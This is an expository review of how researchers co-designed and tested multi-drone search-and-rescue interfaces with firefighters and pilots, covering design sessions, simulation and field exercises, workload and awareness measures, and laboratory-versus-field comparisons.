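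The researchers had been designing a screen for the commander supervising the drones. The firefighters' suggestion that went furthest beyond this extended the system to the rescue boat crew. Radio traffic is heavy at an incident and messages get lost, so they proposed that the system send a pin marking the victim's location directly to the crew as soon as someone confirmed a sighting. The researchers drew up a phone screen for the crew with the pin, the distance, the estimated time of arrival, and the name and radio channel of the person who had confirmed the sighting.

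### The dispute over the full-screen view

The researchers' original layout always showed a panel on the right of the screen with the status of every drone, small video images and current alarms. A commander could enlarge one video. The firefighters objected. "When we find a victim we don't care about anything else," one of them said. They wanted the drone's video to fill the screen as soon as it found a possible victim.

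The full-screen view was a mistake by the standards the researchers had just taught the firefighters. The paper's example of attentional tunnelling is a design that lets one drone's video cover the other drones' status messages. The firefighters had seen the card on attentional tunnelling but still wanted the full-screen view, because they considered this kind of concentration necessary in a rescue.

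Both sides had a good argument. It is hard to confirm a victim in moving video of brown water, and a mistake could send the boat to a log while someone drowns. A larger picture and fewer distractions should help. But the other drones keep flying while the commander looks at the video, and one may lose its link or run low on power. Even a commander focused only on the victim needs to know how much battery the tracking drone has left.

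The researchers gave the firefighters the large view. Each possible victim got a separate tab, marked with the software's confidence that it had found someone, so the commander could examine one sighting at a time. The researchers also added a technical drone operator to the team, whose only job was to manage the drones. The commander could then concentrate on the victim while the operator watched everything else.

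Adding the operator makes attentional tunnelling less dangerous and is better than overruling either side, but it has drawbacks. Much of the appeal of autonomous drones is that one person can supervise several, and a short-staffed department may struggle to provide two people. The two also have to talk to each other, which creates a new opportunity for communication failure. If the tracking drone's battery is failing, the operator has to interrupt a commander who has deliberately shut everything else out. The trainees on the Norwegian drone course, who divided their work in a similar way, sometimes couldn't tell an order from a suggestion.

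The firefighters said they would work through the tabs in order of arrival, clearing each sighting before going on to the next. If the first three sightings are logs and the fourth is a person, that person waits while the commander clears the logs. The commander could use the confidence scores to check a later sighting first, but only if the scores are reliable on that river and in that weather, which the sessions didn't test.

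### Who found which failures

The firefighters identified failures that depend on what happens at a rescue. One asked how the drone would tell a person in the water, perhaps holding on to a branch, from first responders standing on the bank. This is a serious problem for a vision model built to find people, because it could send the commander many useless alarms by correctly detecting every rescuer. The pilots also asked about searching in poor light with infrared cameras, and pointed out that a victim would look different in infrared than in the images used to train the software. They wanted drones to land and notify someone if the wind changed.

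The researchers learned about other failures from flying. The most important was a 30-metre fall caused by a misplaced throttle, which led them to add the card on misaligned interfaces. The South Bend pilots would have had little chance to discover this problem in their own work, because a wrong throttle position has an immediate effect when a person flies a drone by hand. It can go unnoticed only if software flies first and a person takes over later.

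Fixing the problem took several attempts. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* describes the group's earlier drone software and includes part of its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The temporary safeguard there was to train operators to check their switches. Agrawal and colleagues later proposed an alarm and a block on take-off until the controls were in the right position. But a misplaced throttle contributed to another incident in spring 2023, and in *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) concluded that a reminder would not be enough and redesigned the take-off routine. They attributed the pilots' mistakes partly to stress and workload, one of the two demons the original cards had left out.

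The researchers also identified many hazards in discussions among themselves. Before a public river demonstration in April 2018, six team members spent about two and a half hours listing 66 potential hazards, including collisions with geese, according to Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser. Twenty-one concerned preparation before flight and eleven concerned take-off. The team left most of the hardware problems to inspections and checklists, and chose 12 hazards to address in the software and procedures before the demonstration.

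The team later visited the site and saw that the take-off area beside the river was narrow. A small error in satellite positioning could make a drone land on the edge and topple into the water, so they added a visual check before the final landing command. Seeing the site was enough for the team to recognise this problem without a firefighter's expertise.

The two groups found some hazards only by combining what they knew. The emergency responders and city officials wanted to launch drones from a small boat that would serve as a command post. This made sense for a river rescue, but the software's "return to launch" command sent a drone back to its takeoff coordinates. If the boat had moved, the drone would come down in the water. Even if it hadn't, imprecise positioning could make the drone hit someone on board. The researchers noticed this when they checked the request for new hazards. They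 decided to allow launches from the boat but give the drones a fixed home on the bank. A commander then needs to see a drone's home on the map because it can differ from the launch point, and the firefighter in the later walkthrough asked for this.

These examples don't show which group is better at finding failures. The researchers identified their 66 hazards in a meeting held for that purpose, while the firefighters were discussing a screen. The researchers had also written the lost links, mislabelled controllers and false battery returns into the scenarios beforehand, so in those walkthroughs the firefighters were showing how a crew might respond to failures rather than finding them.

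### Did the cards work?

Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure what the firefighters contributed. Two researchers went through the notes from the three design sessions and marked every design contribution, which could be a new idea, a confirmation of an existing decision or a requirement that came without a solution. They then linked each contribution to the awareness concepts it touched on, even if the speaker hadn't used the name on the concept's card.

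| Session | Responders present | Prototype | Cards | Design contributions | References to awareness concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July | 2 | Paper | No | 1 | 4 |
| 28 August | 2 | Executable | Yes | 5 | 19 |
| 2 September | 8 | Executable, revised | Yes | 6 | 29 |

The sessions were about equally long, so their length does not explain the increase. However, the researchers introduced the cards together with the executable prototype and the scenario walkthroughs, and either of those could have produced the increase alone. It is much easier to comment on an alarm that has just gone off than on a paper map. Attendance also rose from two to eight in the last session, although this brought only one more contribution. The drone coordinator attended all three sessions and the chief attended the last two, so both had time to learn about the project and think of suggestions. No comparison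 group worked without the cards, so these effects cannot be separated. The researchers say that more general claims would require controlled studies.

The rise in references to awareness concepts from 4 to 29 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mostly reflects the larger number of contributions. Contributions averaged 4 references each in the first session, 3.8 in the second and 4.8 in the third. The coding may also have favoured the executable prototype. The researchers counted talk of colours, flashing elements, sounds or alarms as a sign of misplaced salience, and talk of image recognition or sensors as a sign of enigmatic autonomy. A prototype with alarms and image recognition will prompt such remarks even from people who have never seen a card.

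Counts this small also depend on how the coders divided up the conversation. They counted one contribution from the July session, although the firefighters had arranged a whole screen and asked to track people, track drones and mark hazards. Other coders might have counted three or four. The researchers did not record the sessions, so that people would speak freely, and relied on two note-takers at each one. This was probably worthwhile for the design work, but it left no full transcript for checking the counts.

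The researchers also gave the firefighters a short questionnaire, and eight people replied. Five strongly agreed that the cards had helped them describe their design ideas, two moderately agreed and one was neutral. Three strongly agreed that the cards had helped them evaluate the design, four moderately agreed and one was neutral. They therefore rated the cards slightly higher for explaining ideas than for judging the screen. This fits the researchers' observation that the firefighters often proposed solutions but less often said whether the design had fully dealt with a demon. The questionnaire doesn't show whether the firefighters found more problems than they would have without the cards, and some may have given favorable answers out of politeness because the researchers had made the cards.

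A fair test of the cards would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could plant a known set of design errors in one prototype and show it to two groups of similar firefighters, only one of which had seen the cards. Someone who didn't know which group was which could then count the errors each group found. The cards are worth trying because they take little time, the firefighters found them useful, and they give both sides a common vocabulary. But until someone runs this test, a safety argument shouldn't rely on them.

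### What the sessions could not test

Design sessions don't reveal some failures. Commanders fall out of the loop when they are tired, bored or busy with something else, but participants in a session have come to look at the screen. The researchers saw no general loss of attention during their visits, even though several real alarms went off at the fire station.

The sessions came closest to testing attention when a simulated drone flew off the edge of the map. The firefighters saw that it had flown away and stopped following it, although the side panel still showed its status. One said afterwards that they hadn't been snoozing but hadn't known what was happening. The researchers added alarms, made the technical operator responsible for such drones and displayed who was responsible for what. They postponed any real test of attention until they could fly outdoors.

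Participants' silence about a problem is also only weak evidence that it is absent. The firefighters never complained of information overload, and the researchers credited this to Endsley's design principles. But in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed students a later version of the interface that also explained the drones' decisions, and 83% could not follow all the simultaneous events. The students were less experienced and had more to read, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how quickly a screen that seemed manageable can become too full.

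The researchers kept real drones out of the sessions because they were changing the prototype within days and hadn't tested it thoroughly enough to fly it near people. A crash could have injured someone and would have damaged the firefighters' trust in the system. They planned to build a more reliable version from the same design before taking it outside.

The researchers set up a review board with the firefighters and the City of South Bend to follow that version through simulations and field tests and judge when it could be used safely and beneficially in a live mission. This gives users influence over a more important decision than the colour of an alarm, provided the board can refuse approval and the developers have to comply. Agrawal and colleagues don't describe the board's voting rules or what evidence it would require.

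The project has since expanded from design sessions to work in the field. The University of Notre Dame's *Fighting for Intelligent Solutions that Save Lives* describes a beach exercise with firefighters from Michigan City, Indiana, and a company formed to sell the technology. A project poster by Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2025), in *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios*, lists a public demonstration of search-and-rescue flights and a successful search for a seven-foot plane lost in a cornfield, but mentions no live emergency mission.

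## Testing prototypes with responders, from simulation to field exercises

The South Bend researchers kept real drones out of their design sessions until they could build a version reliable enough to fly near people. Other teams also have to decide when to start testing outside the meeting room. They usually make their tests more realistic in steps, because each step adds conditions the last one lacked but also costs more and makes mistakes more dangerous.

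### Five test settings

The table lists the settings from cheapest to most realistic. The advice on when to move from one to the next is a rule of thumb rather than an experimental finding.

| Setting | What it can reveal | Cost | Danger | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Whether people notice and understand what a camera shows | Suitable footage and an hour or two of each responder's time | Misplaced confidence in the design | The open questions concern what people would do, not what they see |
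| Interactive simulation | Whether one person can follow several drones, rank alarms and recover from faults | Weeks or months of programming | Misplaced confidence in the design | People cope with planted faults, and new sessions bring only small changes |
| Wizard of Oz (a person secretly plays the machine) | How people respond to abilities the machine doesn't have yet | A skilled operator for each machine and a script to follow | Operator error, if the machine is real | The open questions depend on what the real software can do |
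| Live equipment on a test ground | Problems with radio links, wind, glare and physical controls | Aircraft, pilots, flight permission and a closed site | Crashes and injuries | The equipment behaves predictably and its safeguards have worked in flight |
| Full field exercise | How the system fits with command, radio traffic and the rest of the crew | Dozens of people for an evening or a day | Crashes near people who are busy with something else | An independent review accepts the evidence for limited, supervised use |

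A project can skip a setting or return to an earlier one. If a drone malfunctions on the test ground, engineers will want to reproduce the fault in a simulator, where they can repeat it many times. Teams can use Wizard of Oz testing, in which a person plays the part of the machine, in a simulator, on a test ground or during a full exercise.

Recorded video suits questions about what people can see. A team could show firefighters drone footage of a muddy river, note when each of them spots the person in the water and compare those times with the software's alert. Everyone sees identical conditions, which is impossible outdoors. But the viewer's decisions don't change what happens in the footage, and people may judge danger badly from a chair. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier video experiments on driverless cars in which a pedestrian could choose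 to step into the car's path and still report high confidence.

### Measuring awareness, workload and trust

In an interactive simulation, the participant's choices change what happens next, so the team can measure performance directly, for example by counting missed victims or timing how long a commander takes to confirm a sighting. But a commander can misread the map and still recall the right drone by luck, so researchers often measure awareness, workload and trust too.

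In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, hides the screen and asks questions at each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. In a river search, the researcher might ask which drone raised the last alert (perception), whether that drone has enough power to wait for the boat (comprehension) and which drone will have to land first (projection). The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record, which can show that a commander is less informed than they feel.

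SAGAT's pauses make the mission less realistic, and participants may start memorising battery levels for the next set of questions. Researchers also can't use SAGAT outdoors, because they can't pause a drone in flight or a flowing river. On a test ground, they have to ask a quick question over the radio or reconstruct the commander's understanding afterwards, and both methods are less precise.

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) is a workload questionnaire that participants complete after a mission. They rate six factors: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a higher rating means worse performance. In the full version, they also compare the factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the participant chose it. The overall score is calculated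 by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15.

Suppose a drone commander gives ratings of 80 for mental demand, 70 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 50 for frustration, 40 for performance and 10 for physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 1,000 ÷ 15, or about 67. A plain average would be about 52, because it gives the physical demand of sitting at a screen the same weight as the mental demand. Teams should therefore check which version they are comparing. A low score can also be a bad sign, since a supervisor with nothing to do may have stopped paying attention.

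People fill in trust scales by rating how far they agree with statements about the system, such as that it is competent or acts in their interest. A higher score is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify that trust. Researchers can check this in a simulation by including some false alerts and missed victims, then counting how often people accept the drone's report when it is wrong.

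### Ten Swedish rescue pilots and a heatmap

*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) used all three kinds of measure with ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals, nine of them formally trained drone pilots. Four participants came from the police, three from the Sea Rescue Society and one each from three other organisations.

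The participants joined by video call and supervised a simulated swarm in two missions of about ten minutes each to find a missing person. In one mission, the map included a heatmap based on a lost-person model, which uses past incidents to estimate how far missing people tend to be from where they were last seen. Darker areas were more likely to contain the person. The researchers varied the order of the missions so that practice would not always favour the same one.

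The paper concludes that the heatmap increased trust and reduced workload, but its results support a weaker claim. The trust questionnaire had twelve statements, four each on the system's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ratings differed significantly between the missions on only one, a benevolence statement (p = 0.015). If the heatmap had no effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. This figure is rough because answers from the same person aren't independent, but one significant result in twelve is not much evidence that the heatmap increased trust.

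Workload was only slightly lower with the heatmap. Individual scores ranged from 40 to 81 without it and from 38 to 63 with it, and the researchers report no significance test. The instructions also differed, because the researchers asked for careful attention over a particular area only in the heatmap mission. The pilots rated the heatmap 4.08 out of 7 on average. The researchers call this positive, but it is almost exactly the midpoint.

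The awareness results were worse. Each pilot answered 18 SAGAT questions, and overall they got 54% right. Accuracy was 53% for perception, 47% for comprehension and 63% for projection. Ahlskog and colleagues break the scores down by level and by part of the screen but not by condition, so the study can't show whether the heatmap improved or harmed awareness. One discouraging result for the heatmap, though, is that only two of the ten pilots could say how many drones were flying over it.

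The questions may explain part of the pattern. The researchers asked "Which drone caused the object alert?" for four parts of the screen, and accuracy ranged from 20% to 70%. Four of the six projection questions were "What will happen next in the application?", which could be easier to answer than whether a battery will last. These scores therefore don't establish that pilots predict events better than they understand them. A team planning its own SAGAT questions should base them on decisions the commander has to make, which it can identify from earlier interviews with experts.

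In the interviews, the pilots said they wanted to be able to send a drone home when a low-battery warning appeared, because they could only land it at once or abort the mission. They also wanted to be able to stop a drone to inspect a possible sighting themselves. Messages came too often and disappeared too soon, so one pilot asked for a list that kept each warning until the user removed it. Some suggested that four or five drones would be manageable.

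In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots wore a mixed-reality headset showing a three-dimensional miniature of a building site, and supervised simulated drones inspecting it. The researchers varied the number of drones, up to 15. Results from SAGAT, a test of situation awareness, suggested that the pilots could manage 5 to 10 drones and still know what was going on. With more, they tended to wait for alarms and react to them. Pilots had also changed the design during development. An early version zoomed in automatically on whichever drone they selected, which made them lose track of the wider mission, so the researchers made the zoom gentler.

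This evidence is too weak for a fire department to adopt ten drones as a limit. Building inspection follows a planned route around stationary objects, while a river search can change with one radio call. Xu and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and each of its six pilots accounts for almost 17% of the sample. The Swedish percentages are also fragile because the sample is small. Two correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Small groups of experts can show that a problem exists and often explain why, but they can't measure how common it is.

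Simulations also lack danger, since a pilot who crashes a simulated drone hurts no one and can restart the mission. Gui and colleagues note that virtual and mixed reality still give people a weak sense of being present, which particularly affects judgements about trust. A pilot's trust rating given at a desk may therefore be a poor guide to whether they would let the same drones fly over a crowd.

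### Making mistakes on purpose

Participants in a simulation mostly try to do the right thing, so a team may wait a long time to see what happens when someone flips the wrong switch. Chambers and colleagues developed HIFuzz for DroneResponse to introduce such mistakes deliberately. In fuzz testing, programmers feed software many altered inputs to see what breaks. HIFuzz applies this method to human actions. In one test, the pilot might push the throttle fully up while the drone takes off in a 20-knot wind. Each test specifies the mission, the weather, who acts, which control they use and what the drone must be doing at that moment.

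The tests take place at three levels, with a checkpoint before each increase in realism. At the first level, software imitates the pilot and the drone is simulated, so tests are cheap and can't hurt anyone. At the second, people repeat selected tests on the simulated drone using real hand-held controllers. At the third, they fly a physical drone.

To choose what to test, the researchers read 272 problem reports from their own project and picked two incidents involving pilots' actions. Combining throttle positions, flight modes, winds and settings for the drone's virtual boundary gave about 160,000 possible tests. They ran 700 at the first level and flagged any flight that went too high, lasted too long, landed too fast or failed to finish. Software sorted the results into nine groups of similar flights. The researchers took about an hour to use these groups to choose 29 tests for the second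 level, including typical failures and borderline cases.

Two members of the team carried out those 29 tests, following timed instructions from a phone app. Four reviewers then judged the results. They immediately agreed on only 17 and had to discuss the other 12. In the end, they classified 19 of the 29 as problematic. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed at once, as intended, another flew home, and the third counteracted the command and crashed. The reviewers counted the flight home as a problem too because the drone hadn't done what the pilot asked, though an automatic check for crashes might have passed it.

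The most common problem, which appeared in seven tests and which the team hadn't anticipated, was an autopilot that ignored the human's input and counteracted it. Chambers and colleagues compare this to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. They also found that a switch on the controller let pilots select a mode in which the drone stopped responding to that controller. In another test, the pilot changed to a manual mode at the wrong moment, and the simulated drone climbed to 377 metres before the tester ordered it to land.

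Before a test can move to a physical drone, the team has to analyse its hazards, fix any serious fault and repeat the test in simulation. When the researchers published their results, two tests had entered this checkpoint and they had flown one, which confirmed a fix for the misplaced throttle. The evidence for the third level is therefore thin. There is still good reason to have it, because the project's real drones had a take-off fault for months that never appeared in the simulator.

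HIFuzz is better at showing the consequences of a mistake than at predicting which mistakes people will make. The app told the testers which mistakes to make, and both testers were researchers rather than responders. Firefighters could help by describing mistakes they have made or seen on a busy night, such as picking up the wrong controller. The team could then test each one under hundreds of flight conditions, which no group of firefighters would have time to do.

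### Two Danish sergeants and two real drones

A prototype can be tested with real aircraft before its software is finished. In 2022, three master's students in Denmark tested a tablet app with two senior sergeants from the Danish Emergency Management Agency, who had nine and six years of experience with drones. The test used two drones in the air, and the students flew some of the manoeuvres that were meant to be automatic by hand (Bahodi, Hoang and Buchholdt, 2022, *User Interface Design for UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue*).

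The sergeants tried three ways of controlling a group of drones. They could select drones and send them to a point, appoint one as a leader for the others to follow, or place a "beacon" on the map that attracted or repelled them. Only the first worked in software. For the leader and beacon methods, two of the students acted as the drones' automation, and they told the sergeants they were doing this.

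This openness avoided deception but made real faults harder to recognize. When a lost connection stopped a drone from obeying a command, the sergeants couldn't tell whether the software had failed or a student hadn't moved the drone yet. A team that uses this method should agree on a signal for real faults. It should also log what the hidden operator does, so that it doesn't later blame the design for the operator's delay.

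One sergeant tried to select a second drone and accidentally sent the first one towards it. On the tablet the drones appeared about to collide, and the sergeants briefly panicked because the app gave them no control over altitude. They also kept looking up from the tablet to check that the drones were clear of buildings and poles. This behaviour, which wouldn't have occurred with simulated drones, showed that the screen didn't display height properly.

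The sergeants' preferences surprised the students, who had built the app before they could arrange a visit. The students had expected, based on earlier research, that operators would want as much control as possible. The sergeants wanted to specify a mission in a few steps and let the drones handle the rest, including battery changes and safe distances. They preferred the leader method because it needed the least attention. The students had also included saved missions for places where people often go missing, such as harbours, but the sergeants said they had never had a search they could plan in advance.

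This seems to contradict the Swedish pilots, who wanted more manual control, but the prototypes may explain the difference. The Danish app made the sergeants direct the drones by hand, and they noticed the effort. The Swedish simulation let the pilots do almost nothing except land or abort, so they noticed the lack of control. Because people judge the prototype they try, a team that wants to know how much autonomy responders prefer should let the same people try several levels of it.

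*Challenges and Requirements in Multi-Drone Interfaces* (2023), a later account of work with the Danish emergency services, reports initial findings from three sessions of prototype testing and co-design. The sessions raised questions about how to handle several video feeds, divide information between screens, communicate within the team and control flight. The sergeants had already given an example of how they would divide information between screens. They would plan a search on a rugged tablet but wanted to examine images on the 50-inch screen in their van.

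### Two firefighting exercises in Switzerland

A field exercise can show what happens when a commander, a rescue squad and a crowd all react to a drone at once, which a session with two sergeants can't. For *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, researchers from the University of Zurich added drones to the regular exercises of two volunteer fire departments in autumn 2022. One exercise simulated a building fire with a smoke machine, and the other used a real fire in a forest. The two exercises involved 67 firefighters, 22 bystanders and six people playing victims. The researchers gave the bystanders activities such as volleyball so that they wouldn't all be watching for a fire.

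Each exercise used two drones. A large one carried a spotlight and loudspeaker and gave an overview, while a smaller one searched for victims inside the building or among the trees. They appeared to fly by themselves, but hidden pilots controlled them. The pilots could simulate abilities that the drones lacked and intervene if someone was at risk. The drones reached the scene 5 to 10 minutes before the firefighters, so their commander could plan the rescue on the way.

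The lights worked well. Rescuers followed them to victims in the dark, and nobody objected to them. A firefighter can also look at a light when ready, but can't go back to a spoken message missed while busy. Bystanders said the spotlight made the large drone look more professional.

Firefighters found the drone's loudspeaker useful for moving uninjured people out of the way, but bystanders made most of the complaints about it. In one case, the drone told people to walk along a fence when there was a group at each end, and neither group knew whether the instruction was for them. If both had obeyed, they would have met in the middle. The researchers suggest lighting up the intended group while the drone speaks to it. Bystanders also wanted the drone to give details of the fire, but a commander preferred to withhold them to avoid panic.

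The researchers report that both the audio and the screen caused information overload. The firefighters' clearest complaints were about the tablet, where a drone officer had to pick out important messages from video and alerts and pass them to the commander. After the first exercise, the researchers changed the message box and added a list that ordered messages by time and highlighted the essential ones. The officer in the second exercise liked the pop-up that announced a victim. The two exercises involved different officers and different kinds of fire, so comparing them doesn't prove that the new screen was better.

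Firefighters in Thailand had similar reactions in field trials that Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues reported in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (2025). The firefighters found lights easy to interpret but thought audio messages added to the overload. Many preferred to hear from a human drone pilot, who could explain an ambiguous alert. The agreement between the two countries is encouraging, although Boonyard and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

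Hidden pilots limit what the Swiss exercises can show about autonomy. The firefighters were judging drones guided by human eyesight and common sense, which may have made the drones seem more capable than real software would. The exercises are better evidence about lights, loudspeakers and team roles, because those would work much the same whether a person or software was flying. Researchers who hide an operator should tell participants afterwards, especially if those participants might later encounter the real system on duty.

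The Zurich researchers relied on interviews for their results, conducting 50 right after the exercises, half of them with members of the fire departments. Most were short, averaging between 13 and 19 minutes. Interviewing people straight away captures details before they forget them. Speaking to them separately before the group discusses what happened also helps, because the others can quickly adopt a senior officer's version. In Denmark, the students interviewed both sergeants together so that they could build on each other's ideas, and dropped most of the written questions halfway through because the pauses interrupted the conversation. A team can get both independent accounts and shared ideas by asking each person for a few private notes before the discussion.

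As with interviews about past incidents, someone should check accounts from debriefings against radio recordings and flight logs. Debriefings can also suggest what to test next. One Swiss firefighter feared that crews would rely on the drone and stop searching places where it had found nothing. In the next exercise, organisers could set the drone to miss a volunteer and see whether anyone goes back to look.

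### Rehearsing with AI-simulated participants

Each of the Swiss exercises involved nearly 50 people, and an exercise of that size is expensive to repeat if an instruction turns out to be unclear or a questionnaire omits an important question. Gui and colleagues investigated whether AI could help researchers find such problems beforehand. They asked 20 people to cross a street in front of a real driverless car. The car either stopped or kept going, and it signalled what it would do with lights, with animated eyes or not at all. They then used a vision-language model (AI that interprets both images and text) to create 20 personas modelled on the same people, and showed the personas video of the situation.

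On average the two groups behaved alike, with mean crossing times of 5.25 and 5.07 seconds, and their trust ratings were similar. But the personas varied less than the people, were consistently more confident, and missed some non-verbal cues and complex social behaviour. Five researchers experienced in field studies thought personas could be useful for exploring a new topic, rehearsing a study, and adding data on people who are hard to recruit, such as children or people with disabilities.

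Rehearsal is the most convincing use of personas for a drone project, because it takes few resources and the field study still follows. Using personas to stand in for missing groups is much riskier, because safety often depends on the person who does something unusual, and the personas' behaviour varied less than people's. The researchers could spot the differences only because they had also tested real people. A drone team that used personas in place of frightened children would have nothing to compare them with. Better models may narrow the gap, but the team would still need children's reactions to check whether they had.

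The study involved pedestrians, so it also does not show how well a persona could imitate a firefighter's expertise. A persona might still have helped test the Swiss loudspeaker instruction to walk along the fence. If the persona had misunderstood it, the researchers would have had a reason to reword it. A correct interpretation would have given them little reassurance, though, because the confusion arose from where two groups of people happened to be standing.

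## What field use reveals that laboratory testing misses

In the 2000s, several teams each tested a product in both the laboratory and the field to see whether the field revealed more. They worked with handheld computers rather than drones, and they reached opposite conclusions. Records of drones and robots at real disasters are more relevant to river rescue, but they cover only what went wrong and include no laboratory tests of the same machines for comparison.

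### One product in two settings

Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004), in *Is it Worth the Hassle?*, tested a prototype patient record on a handheld computer whose display changed as a nurse moved from room to room. Six nurses used it in a laboratory furnished as two hospital wards joined by a corridor, with students lying in the beds. Six others used it with real patients during their morning work at a Danish hospital.

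| Severity | Problems in total | Found in the mock ward | Found in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Serious | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| Cosmetic | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 37 | 36 | 23 |

The hospital evaluation took 65 person-hours, compared with 34 for the laboratory evaluation, and found one additional problem. Some hospital nurses doubted whether the system had correctly saved what they entered. Nurses in the laboratory's mock ward may have had less reason to worry, because their patients were students pretending to be ill and a lost temperature reading could not harm them.

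The laboratory sessions revealed more problems partly because the researchers set tasks that covered the whole system. Nobody at the hospital happened to use the note-taking function, so its faults didn't show up there. The laboratory sessions were also longer, lasting 20 to 40 minutes compared with an average of 15 at the hospital. Some of the extra problems may matter little in practice. For example, only the laboratory nurses chose to use the device's pen, and most of them had trouble finding somewhere to put it between tasks.

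Counting problems also leaves out how many people each one affected, which matters for safety. The display changed by itself when a nurse entered a room, and this counts as a problem found in both settings, but it confused all six nurses at the hospital and only one in the laboratory. A team that had tested only in the mock ward would have known about the problem but probably given it a low priority.

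The mock ward was also an unusually good laboratory, because the researchers had studied work on a real ward and based the tasks on what they saw there. Their result supports studying the field before building a test at least as much as it supports testing in a laboratory. They also suggest that field time may be better spent on getting the design right in the first place.

Nielsen, Overgaard and colleagues (2006) responded with *It's Worth the Hassle!* They evaluated another mobile system the same way in the laboratory and in the field, and found significantly more problems in the field, including some with mental load that had not appeared in the laboratory.

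The settings explain much of the disagreement. Kjeldskov and Skov (2014), in *Was it Worth the Hassle?*, point out that the participants in the 2006 study were apprentices at a technical school. They sat at a table for the laboratory test and went to the school's warehouse, which resembled a real workplace, for the field test. The warehouse was closer to the mock ward than to the hospital. If so, the two results are compatible, because a staged workplace revealed more than a table but a real workplace added little to a well-staged one. Kjeldskov and Skov were defending their own earlier paper, but readers can check their point against the descriptions of the rooms.

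Kjeldskov and Skov's review found 16 studies comparing laboratory and field testing, none of which had repeated the nurses' experiment. "Field" could mean a train seat, a city centre at rush hour or the area just outside a research building. One study with 20 people in each setting found no difference in the number of problems, though the field test took twice as long. Another found more problems on a train than at a table, which fits the pattern seen in the warehouse. Kjeldskov and Skov concluded that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field, rather than whether to go. They also criticised both kinds of test for observing people only briefly, since many difficulties appear only over weeks of use.

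### Expertise or realism?

None of these comparisons separates the realism of the setting from the expertise of the participants. An earlier experiment comes closer. Kjeldskov and Skov (2003), in *Evaluating the Usability of Mobile Systems*, tested a handheld device that let a ship's captain and an officer on deck coordinate mooring by exchanging text commands. Three groups, each of three pairs, tried it.

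| Participants | Setting | Problems found | Found by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students | Laboratory | 37 | 5 |
| Sailors | Laboratory, with a paper mock-up of the ship and its controls | 40 | 6 |
| Sailors | Full ship simulator | 36 | 12 |

The totals are almost the same, but the problems differ. Of the 58 problems found, the students missed 21. Sailors in the laboratory found nine of those, and the other twelve appeared only in the simulator. Taken at face value, expertise accounts for the nine and realism for the twelve.

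Some of those twelve were important. In the simulator, the captain had to steer a large ship in bad weather and traffic, and conditions sometimes changed after he had sent a command. The device could not cancel the command, so he had to reach the officer by other means. Nobody in the laboratory wanted to cancel a command, not even the sailors, because nothing there changed their plans. Participants in the simulator also often missed updates on the handheld screen while they attended to the ship. A drone commander with a radio in each ear would probably miss such updates too.

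The experiment lacked the most useful comparison group, students in the simulator, so it can't show whether the sailors' expertise was necessary there or whether anyone would have wanted to cancel a command in a storm. In the laboratory, the sailors had the paper mock-up but the students didn't, so some of the nine extra problems may be due to the mock-up. With six people in each group, a few chance discoveries could change the counts, and the researchers had not yet rated the severity of the problems.

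The sailors in the more realistic simulator test missed 22 problems that had appeared in the laboratory. The researchers could not tell whether those problems don't matter at sea or the sailors were too busy to run into them. A team with the resources to run both tests should therefore keep the simple laboratory test.

The most revealing setting was an indoor simulator rather than the sea, which complicates the claim about field exercises. The simulator did have realistic controls, competing work and a changing situation.

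### Robots and drones at real disasters

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot in search-and-rescue or military use, including the search of the World Trade Center ruins. The robots ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Common causes were unstable control systems, designs suited to only a narrow range of conditions, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video.

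Those figures mean that a successful demonstration proves little. If failures occur at a steady rate, such a robot would fail at least once in only about 2% to 8% of half-hour demonstrations, but in 45% to 86% of 12-hour shifts. The robots are now two decades out of date, so the list of causes of failure is more useful today than the failure rates.

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed more recent reports on about 450 dives by Sentry, an autonomous underwater research vehicle, and also found that mechanical and electrical faults were the most common kind of failure. Many failures did not end the dive. In one case, a methane sensor attached to Sentry caused so much uneven drag that the vehicle wandered off its planned lines, although it still covered the required depths. Recording only whether each mission finished would have missed this. Two language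 models sorted the reports, and the researchers settled the roughly one-third on which the models disagreed, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat uncertain.

Drones sold to emergency services are more reliable than the early ground robots, and their recorded problems have more to do with people. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has worked at many disasters, attributes more than half of the failures in disaster deployments to human error. The paper gives examples from two disasters in 2018. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, where the team once worked more than 24 hours at a stretch, a drone hovered but would not climb and take pictures. The pilot eventually found that an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the mainland was still in the settings. After Hurricane Michael in Florida, two squads mapping neighbouring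 areas specified overlapping regions, and their drones met at the same height. One squad saw the danger and aborted its flight, but it was unclear whether the other had noticed.

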